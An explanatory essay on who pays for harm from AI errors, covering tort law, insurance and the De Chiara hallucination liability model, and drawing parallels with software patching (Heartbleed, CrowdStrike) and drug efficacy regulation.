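Jake Moffatt had much better evidence against Air Canada, a screenshot of its chatbot's advice. The chatbot had wrongly said that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a reduced fare afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

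### Losses that nobody sues over

Moffatt's award would hardly have paid for a lawyer. He could pursue his claim because the tribunal handles small claims online at low cost, but many people would still have given up. Suppose an AI service gives 50,000 customers an answer that costs each of them $40. Few of them would spend a day in court to recover $40, even though together they lost $2 million.

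A class action lets many victims sue together. It works best when a company has done the same thing to all of them, such as when a bank charges every customer the same unlawful fee. A chatbot may give each customer a slightly different answer, and customers may have relied on it to different degrees, so they can have trouble proving a common wrong.

Many legal systems also restrict claims for money lost without injury or damage to property, because one mistake can cost a long chain of people money. The restriction has exceptions for some false statements, including the kind Air Canada's chatbot made. But it matters a great deal for AI, because people who get a wrong tax answer or spend an afternoon looking for a court case the AI invented lose only money and time.

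### Firms that cannot pay

A court can't collect more than a company owns. Lawyers call people with too little money to pay what they owe "judgment proof," and the economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a firm's unchecked AI has a 4% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, and each $69,300 spent on checks halves that chance. The socially optimal budget is about $299,600. Under strict liability, a firm with assets of $20 million spends only about $207,900, because it ignores the $30 million of harm it could not pay for.

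Shavell showed that a negligence rule can do better. If courts accept $299,600 of checking as reasonable care, a firm that spends that much owes nothing after an accident. For the firm with $20 million, this is slightly cheaper than spending $207,900 and expecting to pay $100,000 in damages. A firm with only $10 million still does better by spending $138,600 and risking damages. The rule also requires courts to know how much checking is reasonable, and they have few precedents for AI.

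The largest developers can cover large liabilities. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS, and OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. Small deployers, such as a start-up that sells tax advice generated by someone else's model, are more likely to be unable to pay for ordinary errors.

A large enough disaster would bankrupt any developer. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed its assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be greater.

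### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Victims may not know whom to sue. Derek Mobley, who says that automated screening unfairly rejected his job applications, sued the software company Workday rather than the employers that used its software. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. CSIS describes the lawsuit as a live test case.

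*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models how the choice of who pays affects both checking and accuracy. The deployer is an expert, such as a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or go to trial. In one numerical example, settling is worth nothing and a trial gains the lawyer 4 units. But there is a 30% chance that the case is bad, and then a trial does 20 units of harm to someone else and 4 to the lawyer's reputation.

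The events unfold in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its AI more reliable, and sets a price.
2. The lawyer sees the price but not the spending, and decides whether to buy.
3. The AI recommends a trial or a settlement. A reliable recommendation is correct, while a hallucinated one is correct half the time, by luck.
4. The lawyer can pay 0.2 units for a check that exposes 80% of hallucinations.
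5. The lawyer settles or goes to trial, and if a trial that the AI recommended does harm, whoever is liable pays for it.

Suppose the AI is reliable half the time and recommends a trial. A lawyer who is liable for the harm will check the output. A third of the time, the check exposes a hallucination. A trial would then lose 3.2 units on average, so the lawyer settles. The check is worth about 1.07 units, five times its cost.

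If the developer is liable, the lawyer risks only their reputation. Even after finding a hallucination, the lawyer would expect to gain 2.8 units from a trial and would go ahead. Checking wouldn't change that decision, so the lawyer has no reason to pay for it. If a court could find out what the check found, the lawyer would have even less reason to check, because they could lose their protection from liability.

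The developer has the opposite incentives. When the lawyer is liable, the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it doesn't pay for errors and can't charge more for an improvement the lawyer can't see. When the developer is liable and the lawyer doesn't check, each extra percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.03 units in expected damages, so it improves the AI until the next point would cost more than that.

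The illustration gives the following results at three levels of starting reliability. The gain is what the lawyer and developer earn together after paying for all the harm.

| Starting reliability | Lawyer liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stays at 50%, lawyer checks, gain 1.12 | Rises to 63%, no check, gain 0.99 |
| 70% | Stays at 70%, lawyer checks, gain 1.74 | Rises to 80%, no check, gain 1.78 |
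| 90% | Stays at 90%, no check, gain 2.36 | Rises to 98%, no check, gain 2.60 |

Holding the lawyer liable is the better rule when the AI's starting reliability is below about 65%, because the lawyer's checks are then worth more than the developer's improvements. Below about 14%, a liable lawyer wouldn't use the AI at all. Holding the developer liable is better above that 65% level, and above about 89% lawyer liability has no advantage because even a liable lawyer stops checking.

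These percentages depend on the illustration's numbers and don't describe any real product. Still, the model suggests charging deployers when the AI often errs and they have an easy, effective check, such as looking up a citation, and charging developers when the AI is accurate enough that deployers will rely on it anyway.

Several other results complicate the choice:

- A lawyer with a lot of reputation to lose may check even when the developer is liable. But if those checks catch 80% of hallucinations, improving the AI saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages. Better checkers can therefore lead to a less reliable AI.
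- If the developer were liable only when the lawyer had checked, lawyers would check more, sometimes just to escape liability. Courts would also need proof that they had checked. Once the AI was so good that nobody checked it, the developer would have no reason to improve it.
- Splitting the damages gives each side part of the incentive.
- With no liability at all, the lawyer checks too little and the developer spends nothing on reliability.

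If buyers could see how reliable the AI was, holding the lawyer liable would give the best result on both counts, because the lawyer would then pay more for a better AI. Trustworthy error rates would therefore remove much of the reason to hold developers liable.

De Chiara and colleagues assume that there is a single developer and that both sides can pay for all the harm. They cite a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier, who found that when users can't pay in full, charging the manufacturer for the shortfall may help. That could matter for AI, where many deployers are much smaller than the developers that supply them.

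### European law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and it counts AI developers as manufacturers. Developers can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect on these claims.

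The Directive covers products that go on the market after December 8, 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive. Each member state must also write the new rules into its own law. By summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and another twelve had drafts, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* by the international law firm Reed Smith.

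The Directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| Loss caused by a defective AI system | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's property | Yes, unless it is used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless it is used for work |
| Money lost without any of the above | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | No, not by itself |
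| Losses suffered by a company | No |

The Directive would let a person claim for a house that burns down because of faulty AI software in the heating system, but not for tax overpaid because of an AI's wrong answer. It does not treat information, such as e-books and media files, as a product. It is unclear from the text whether a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug is defective software or has merely supplied bad information.

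Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove fully, the court can also presume the defect or the link if the victim shows that it is likely. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense for some products.

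Victims brought few cases under the 1985 directive. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law quoted by CSIS, expects little change, arguing that the new directive keeps the limits that made the old one "largely ineffective in the first place".

Victims depend on national law for losses that the Directive leaves out, such as money lost through a wrong answer. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these cases easier to prove by letting courts request evidence from AI companies and presume, in certain conditions, that the AI had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it and withdrew it in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

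### American law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm from AI outputs. Victims mostly rely on state rules about negligence, defective products, contracts and defamation. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. De Chiara and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the law also protects AI developers, whose models learn from other people's text but compose any false statements themselves.

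In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. This distinction resembles the European one between software and information, and could also exclude many cases in which the only defect is a false answer.

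California has passed more AI laws than most states, but they do little to settle who pays when an AI causes harm. Since January 2026, one of them has barred companies that build, modify or use an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own, as Air Canada tried to do. The law doesn't decide which of those companies is responsible. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes another California law, signed in September 2025, that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. It limits penalties to $1 million and, unlike a bill the governor vetoed a year earlier, doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm.

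### What insurers exclude

Insurance can help when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes. The insurer has the money to compensate victims, and it can charge careless firms more. But if it doesn't charge them more, insurance creates moral hazard.

Many business insurance policies date from before generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover it by default. Insurers are now preparing to change this. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions written by Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers:

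- One removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
- Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- A third removes cover for injury and property damage connected with a firm's products or completed work.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and to a firm's failure to notice that someone else's material came from an AI. A law firm with this exclusion might not be covered if it relied on an expert's report that cited sources invented by an AI.

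CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Insurers with approval don't necessarily use the exclusions. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations have no cover. That count probably overstates the problem, because each type of insurance is meant for only some risks, and a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk.

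CSIS worries that the exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, but they could either increase or reduce checking. A firm with $50 million that loses its cover for a $5 million claim would have to pay the claim itself, so it has more reason to check. A firm with $100,000 has little more to lose than before, and its victims can no longer collect from an insurer.

### What new AI policies require

A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate. Somebody has to check outputs against reality to set that rate and to find out whether the system has met it. Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insures.

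Other insurers rely on less direct evidence. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI, but the answers don't show how often their AI is wrong. Coverage limits are also small compared with the largest AI claims. Armilla covers hallucinations and poor performance up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million.

Firms that use someone else's model are harder to insure because they can't show the insurer how it works. AXA XL's generative AI cover, for example, is only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for users of services such as ChatGPT. Insurers also fear that one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once, because they normally rely on most customers not having a loss in the same year.

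### Whether cyber insurance made firms more careful

Insurance against computer break-ins developed in a similar way. Insurers removed these losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cover, which took about 20 years to become a mainstream product. Whether this cover made customers more secure is disputed.

In a 2025 study that CSIS summarizes, Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

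Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive. It credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Companies had other reasons to adopt it, so its spread doesn't show how much insurers contributed. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurance can reward safer AI as it once rewarded safer buildings, but all three work for or advise AIUC, which sells such insurance.

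Both accounts may be right, because insurers can enforce some precautions more easily than others. An insurer can ask for proof that every employee's login requires a second step. But it would have to check a sample of the AI's answers itself to find out whether employees are checking them properly.

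## Selling first and fixing later: the record of software

Software companies were selling faulty products long before AI companies were, and on similar terms. Their contracts disclaim liability for most of the losses a fault causes. They can also send customers fixes after the sale, so they can postpone some of the checking.

### Why sellers release early

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a seller who decides when to release a program and how much to spend on patches, which repair copies already sold. Writing a patch costs about the same however many people install it.

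Suppose a seller can release a program now or spend three more months removing bugs. Getting the program a month earlier is worth $10 to each customer. The extra bugs in the early version would do each customer $50 of damage if left unfixed, but only $10 if the seller patched them soon after release. Fixing them after release costs the seller $1 million more than fixing them before. Customers know all this and pay more for a program worth more to them.

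Without patches, early release gives each customer $30 of extra use and $50 of damage, so the seller waits. With patches, the damage falls to $10 and each customer comes out $20 ahead. The seller then has to sell enough copies to cover the $1 million:

| Customers | Value added by early release | Extra cost of fixing bugs later | Seller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | Wait |
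| 50,000 | $1 million | $1 million | Either |
| 1 million | $20 million | $1 million | Release now |

A carmaker can't spread the cost of repairs this way, because each faulty car needs its own repair. If a recall cost $25 per car, the company would lose $5 per customer by releasing early, no matter how many cars it sold. Arora and colleagues find that market size has no effect on quality for physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a maker of physical goods would, but spends more on support afterwards.

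Early release can be good for buyers, and the model implies that a monopolist releases too late, with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Because a monopolist keeps its price high, it sells to fewer people than could benefit, and the smaller market gives it less reason to hurry. If 80,000 people could use the program in the example but the monopolist sells to only 40,000, it waits, even though releasing early to all 80,000 would create a net gain of $600,000.

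An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), adds a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product releases sooner than a monopolist would, and with more bugs. Its customers are still better off than the monopolist's, because they get the program earlier and the firm invests more in patching it. Competition may also speed up repairs. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws shared by several companies' products and found evidence that competition affects how long customers wait for a patch.

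In the worked example, early release is efficient because the damage falls on customers, who can foresee it and therefore pay less. If each early copy also did $25 of damage to third parties, early release would do more harm than good, but the seller would still choose it.

Customers also have to install the patches. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers, mostly ones whose owners had not installed the patch. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the attack led hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments, which affected patients who had no part in the delay.

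AI developers mostly sell online services, where the seller can fix a defect for all users at once. *Patching the Cloud* models a seller of this kind, which runs the software itself and so bears more of the cost of defects than a seller of installed programs. In the model, it still releases earlier and with more defects. When repairs are easy, making a seller bear more of that cost may not lead to fewer defects at launch.

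### Why weak security pays

Bugs that let attackers in are a harder case, because customers can rarely judge how secure a program is. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security fails when the people who could protect a system don't suffer if it breaks.

Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that a firm's security budget is a poor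 measure of how well it checks.

Anderson also explains why a software company may rush. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, and switching to another is expensive, as it is with AI models. The first company to win a large following can therefore keep it for years. Anderson describes the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it rational in many markets. Strict security can also reduce a company's sales, because it makes work harder for the outside programmers whose applications attract customers.

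Testing is also less effective against attackers than against accidents. In a version of Anderson's example, a program has a million bugs, and each takes on average a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one. A defender who tests 100,000 times as long finds nearly 100,000, but has only about a 10% chance of finding the attacker's bug. Removing a whole class of bugs, for example with a better programming tool, may help more than extra testing.

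### The 2002 estimate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hired the research institute RTI to estimate the cost of poor software testing. RTI's report, *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), put it at $59.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of American output at the time.

RTI surveyed 14 software developers and 277 users in financial services and in car and aircraft manufacturing. It asked what bugs cost them and compared those costs with the costs in two hypothetical cases. In the first, developers find every bug at the stage of development where they introduce it. In the second, which RTI considered feasible, developers have better testing tools and users receive software with half as many bugs.

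| Annual saving | Every bug found at once | Feasible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | $21.2 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Users | $38.3 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Total | $59.5 billion | $22.2 billion |

Users therefore bore 64% of the larger figure. Their cost was partly time spent dealing with errors and partly money spent avoiding them, for instance on backup systems. Halving the number of bugs would save less than half of this cost, because a company that expects even a few errors still needs a backup system.

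The 64% figure depends heavily on how RTI scaled up its results. It multiplied developers' costs by the number of software testers in the country, and users' costs by the number of employees in manufacturing and services. In the two industries it surveyed, users bore only about 48% of the cost. Their share was about 80% in car and aircraft manufacturing but 30% in financial services. These industries made up 5% of the economy, and RTI called the national totals approximations. It also left out households, government and failures that kill people. Including them would have raised the total.

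The estimate is weak evidence that companies chose to test too little. RTI measured the cost of lacking good tools but did not compare the savings from better tools with the cost of developing them. Much of what it recommended, such as standard test data and shared ways to measure quality, would help every company, so no single company had much reason to pay for it.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014 much of the web depended on it, but the project had one full-time employee. It received about $2,000 a year in donations and earned less than $1 million a year from contract work.

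OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets a computer confirm that a connection still works. The computer sends a short message, states how long the message is, and gets the same message back. A volunteer wrote the code in 2011 and one of the project's main developers reviewed it, but neither noticed that OpenSSL never checked the stated length. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the secret key that proved the website's identity.

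The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012. Two years later, a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon each found the flaw, which Codenomicon named Heartbleed. About half a million websites were vulnerable. Thieves used the flaw to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from Canada's tax agency. The trade publication eWeek guessed that the cleanup would cost at least $500 million, but nobody has a reliable total.

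OpenSSL published a patch on the day it announced the flaw. The patch stopped further leaks but couldn't make a stolen key secret again, so each website also had to replace its key. Durumeric and colleagues scanned popular sites in the following weeks and found that only about 10% of the vulnerable ones had replaced the certificates tied to these keys.

One test message with a false length would have exposed the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. Every company that used OpenSSL would have gained from such a test, but each could hope that somebody else had done it. A dollar a year from each vulnerable website would have brought in 250 times what the project received in donations. After Heartbleed, 13 technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to support shared software, and some of this money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Companies could therefore cooperate without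 a law, but they did so only after seeing the damage that neglect could do.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small files that describe new threats.

According to CrowdStrike's analysis, one part of its Falcon software expected 21 pieces of information about each event, but another part supplied only 20. Earlier files and the tests allowed any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never checked it. On July 19, 2024, a new file required Falcon to check that position. Falcon tried to read memory it wasn't permitted to access, and Windows crashed.

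An automatic checker had approved the file because it was built on the same assumption that there would be 21 pieces of information. CrowdStrike relied on this checker and on its own earlier tests, and sent the file to customers everywhere at once. Installing it on one ordinary Windows computer first would probably have revealed the fault, and sending it to a small group of customers first would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike had a reason to move fast, since customers remain exposed to a new threat until the file arrives, but a test of a few minutes would have reduced their protection only slightly. The company has since added both precautions.

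CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the computers that had crashed couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. The insurance analysts Parametrix put the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's revenue for the year. They expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of those losses. The estimate leaves out losses to smaller companies, stranded passengers and patients whose operations were postponed.

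Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. Delta's chief executive said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice (Fortune, 2024). CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems for its slow recovery, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. United Airlines had fully recovered in about three days, while Delta's disruption lasted well into the following week, so some of Delta's loss may have been avoidable.

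The companies, their customers and their insurers have been arguing in court about who should pay:

- **Delta against CrowdStrike.** In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, but dismissed some of its fraud claims, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. Delta had already dropped its product liability claim (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists the changes). The ruling lets Delta try to prove its case and doesn't decide who was at fault.
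- **Passengers against Delta.** Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, reports that a federal judge revived some of the passengers' claims in January 2026 and blocked others.
- **An insurer against United.** Homesite asked a federal court in July 2026 to rule that it owes United nothing. United has to absorb the first $50 million of its loss before this insurance pays, and Homesite alleges that the airline is counting money it has already recovered from others towards that amount (Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, describes the complaint).

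Gross negligence matters to Delta because courts often refuse to apply a contract's cap on damages when a company was grossly negligent. Gizmodo reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court either to reject the case or to limit damages to single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claims.

Customers and investors punished CrowdStrike only mildly. Its share price fell by more than a third in two weeks but recovered within a year, and the company reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue in the next quarter. Customers may have judged that one bad failure did not outweigh years of protection, or that switching would cost too much.

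### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Anderson's retrospective *Security Economics* notes that the EU has adopted studies from the field as policy. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, goes much further and makes sellers responsible for the security of software and connected devices. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The main rules apply from December 11, 2027:

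- Sellers may not put a product on the market with known flaws that attackers could exploit.
- They must test its security regularly and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.
- They must take care over components made by others, including free ones such as OpenSSL, and tell the maintainers about any flaws they find.

Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Nonprofit organizations that support free software have lighter duties and face no fines.

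The Act still lets companies sell first and fix later, but it requires them to make the fixes. The Act also favors automatic updates, which would have helped many of WannaCry's victims. But automatic updates can spread a faulty file as quickly as a good one, so they make testing before release more important. Most sellers will assess their own compliance.

The Act will do little about wrong AI answers because it covers security, and a chatbot misstating a tax rule is not a security flaw. It also leaves out many services that run purely online.

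### What a patch can't undo

An AI developer can replace a faulty model, much as a software company can patch every copy of a program, but the new model improves only later outputs. The correction comes too late if a doctor has already prescribed the wrong dose or a company has built a factory because of a bad forecast.

Without patches, early release in the worked example gives each customer $30 of extra use but does $50 of damage. A seller that bore all the damage would wait. But if customers can't foresee the damage and the seller bears only a fifth of it, or $10, the seller releases early, just as it would if a patch repaired most of the harm.

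Software errors can also cause irreversible harm, such as Heartbleed's stolen keys and Delta's canceled flights. But many bugs do little harm before a patch arrives, while a wrong AI answer may do all its harm the first time somebody acts on it.

Programs written by AI have the same advantages as other software. A company can run thousands of automatic tests on every change, even when its human reviewers can't keep up, and later patch the faults that the tests missed. But automatic tests can miss a serious fault. CrowdStrike tested Falcon's new feature before releasing it, but none of the tests made the program read the 21st input, so they missed the fault.

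## Results that arrive late: the record of medicines

A useless medicine can stay on sale for decades, because patients recover or die for many reasons and a doctor can't tell what the drug contributed. Many software faults, by contrast, appear as soon as somebody runs the program with an input that triggers them.

Suppose 60% of patients recover from an illness untreated, and a good drug raises that to 70%. If a doctor gives the good drug to 20 patients and a useless one to another 20, there is about a 30% chance that at least as many will recover on the useless drug. A trial needs roughly 350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a drug is a credence good even for the doctor who prescribes it, and a company that skips the trial may lose no sales.

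### The drugs already on sale in 1962

From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but usually not that it worked. In 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the sedative thalidomide to thousands of severe birth defects, Congress required companies to show in controlled trials that a new drug was effective. The FDA also had to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone. About 4,000 of them were still on sale, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

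This review is close to a natural experiment, because for 24 years companies had mostly decided for themselves how thoroughly to test whether their drugs worked.

The FDA gave the first stage of the review to the National Academy of Sciences. *The Drug Efficacy Study* (National Academy of Sciences) describes how 180 specialists in thirty panels read the companies' evidence, the FDA's files and the medical literature, and judged each claim for each drug separately. They covered about 3,400 products with 16,000 approved uses. The FDA then gathered more evidence, held hearings and made the final decisions. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces the FDA's later count of the products that passed.

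| Stage | Finding |
|---|---|
| Panels, 1969 | 12% of drugs were effective for all their claims |
| Panels, 1969 | 40% of claimed uses rated below "effective" |
| FDA, by 1984 | About 2,225 of 3,400 products were effective for at least one use |
| FDA, by 1984 | About one-third of the drugs were ineffective |

"Ineffective" here meant that a drug lacked good evidence, so a useful drug that nobody had tested properly could get that rating. The counts also don't show how often doctors prescribed each drug. But companies had been selling about a third of these products for years without good evidence that they worked for anything.

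Sellers could also profit from delay, because the FDA lets a drug stay on the market until the agency makes a final decision. In 1976, the FDA proposed to reclassify several hormone combinations as lacking evidence (*Certain Drugs Containing Fluoxymesterone and Ethinyl Estradiol*). The case eventually included Syntest, a tablet for menopausal symptoms. Its maker asked for a hearing in 2003 and withdrew the request in August 2025, according to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026). The FDA ruled against the tablet in May 2026, but by August it had twice postponed the date the ruling takes effect (notice listed in Modern Action's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, 2026). The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* shows five other cases still open.

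### What the proof cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law did more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs based on new chemicals each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman concluded that the law did not make ineffective drugs any less common, and that it cost a net $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented.

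Suppose companies would still have introduced 42 drugs a year without the law, of which 28 worked and 14 didn't. Each working drug is worth $100 million to patients. With the law, companies introduce 16 drugs and all of them work, so patients gain $1.6 billion. If each useless drug wastes $20 million, patients do better without the law, gaining about $2.5 billion. The law is worth having only if each useless drug does more than about $86 million of harm, for instance by keeping patients from a treatment that works.

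Peltzman thought useless drugs did little harm because doctors would soon stop prescribing them. If the 1962 law had been screening out many such drugs, drugs introduced after it should have kept their sales better than earlier ones, but he saw little sign of that.

The efficacy review casts doubt on this reasoning, because steady sales don't show that a drug works if doctors kept prescribing drugs that had no good evidence behind them. But the review doesn't settle the matter. About seven in eight new products between 1951 and 1962 were combinations or new versions of existing chemicals, which Peltzman's count of 42 leaves out. The drugs that failed the review may have been concentrated among these products, and patients would have lost little without them.

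Some of the decline probably had causes other than the law, such as a shortage of good leads. Economists who compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser in the 1960s, found that drug companies got less from their research in both countries, though the fall was steeper in the United States. Still, testing did become much more expensive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at 10 to 20 times its level in the early 1960s.

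Peltzman's general point, that waiting for proof can cause deaths, has held up better than his exact figures. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits for health and the wider economy. Regulators have a reason to be too slow, because the public can see the victims of a bad drug but can't identify the people who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner.

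### Why companies avoid long trials

Required trials also influence which drugs companies develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a drug for cancer that had spread. Most of these patients die within five years, so the trial had enough deaths to compare after only 3 years. The other tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate and took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

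A patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for it before trials begin. Every year of testing therefore uses up a year of protection from cheap copies. In a simplified version of Budish and colleagues' model, the company has a monopoly for this share of the drug's useful life:

1 − δ^(20 − t)

Here t is the number of years in trials, and δ is the value of a year's use compared with the same use one year earlier, allowing for interest and the chance that a better drug comes along. If δ is 0.95, the share is 58% after a 3-year trial and 10% after an 18-year trial. After a 20-year trial it is zero.

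Impatience makes this worse. If managers discount profits by a further 5% a year, beyond what society would, the shares fall to 36% and 4%. Society also prefers quick results, but patients go on benefiting after the patent expires, so a long trial reduces the company's reward faster than it reduces the benefit to everyone. (American law extends some drug patents, which the model leaves out.)

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. They counted nearly 12,000 trials open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not spread, and about 500 aimed at prevention. When the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer trials.

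That pattern alone doesn't prove that long trials put companies off, because there may be fewer scientific opportunities in early cancers. Blood cancers provide a test, because their trials can be short even when patients live a long time. Researchers can tell from blood counts and bone marrow whether a leukemia drug is working, and the FDA accepts such measures as surrogate endpoints, which stand in for survival. Among blood cancers, those with better survival did not have fewer trials. Where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, so blood cancers do not seem to attract more research for some unrelated reason.

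A government that cared only about patients would also favor quicker projects, so favoring them doesn't show that companies underinvest. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the survival rate, the number of public trials fell by about 9% and the number of private trials by about 13%. Nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. The six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer each relied on either a surrogate endpoint or mainly public money.

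They also estimated what would have happened if every cancer had allowed trials as short as those for blood cancers. Average five-year survival in the other cancers would have been about 13 percentage points higher, or roughly one extra year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that adds up to 890,000 lost years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from $7 billion to $172 billion.

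The estimate counts the years lost because results were slow, whether or not companies' bad incentives were the cause. Some would have been lost even if companies had chosen the trials that were best for society, because a faster test helps everyone.

### Fast substitutes for slow results

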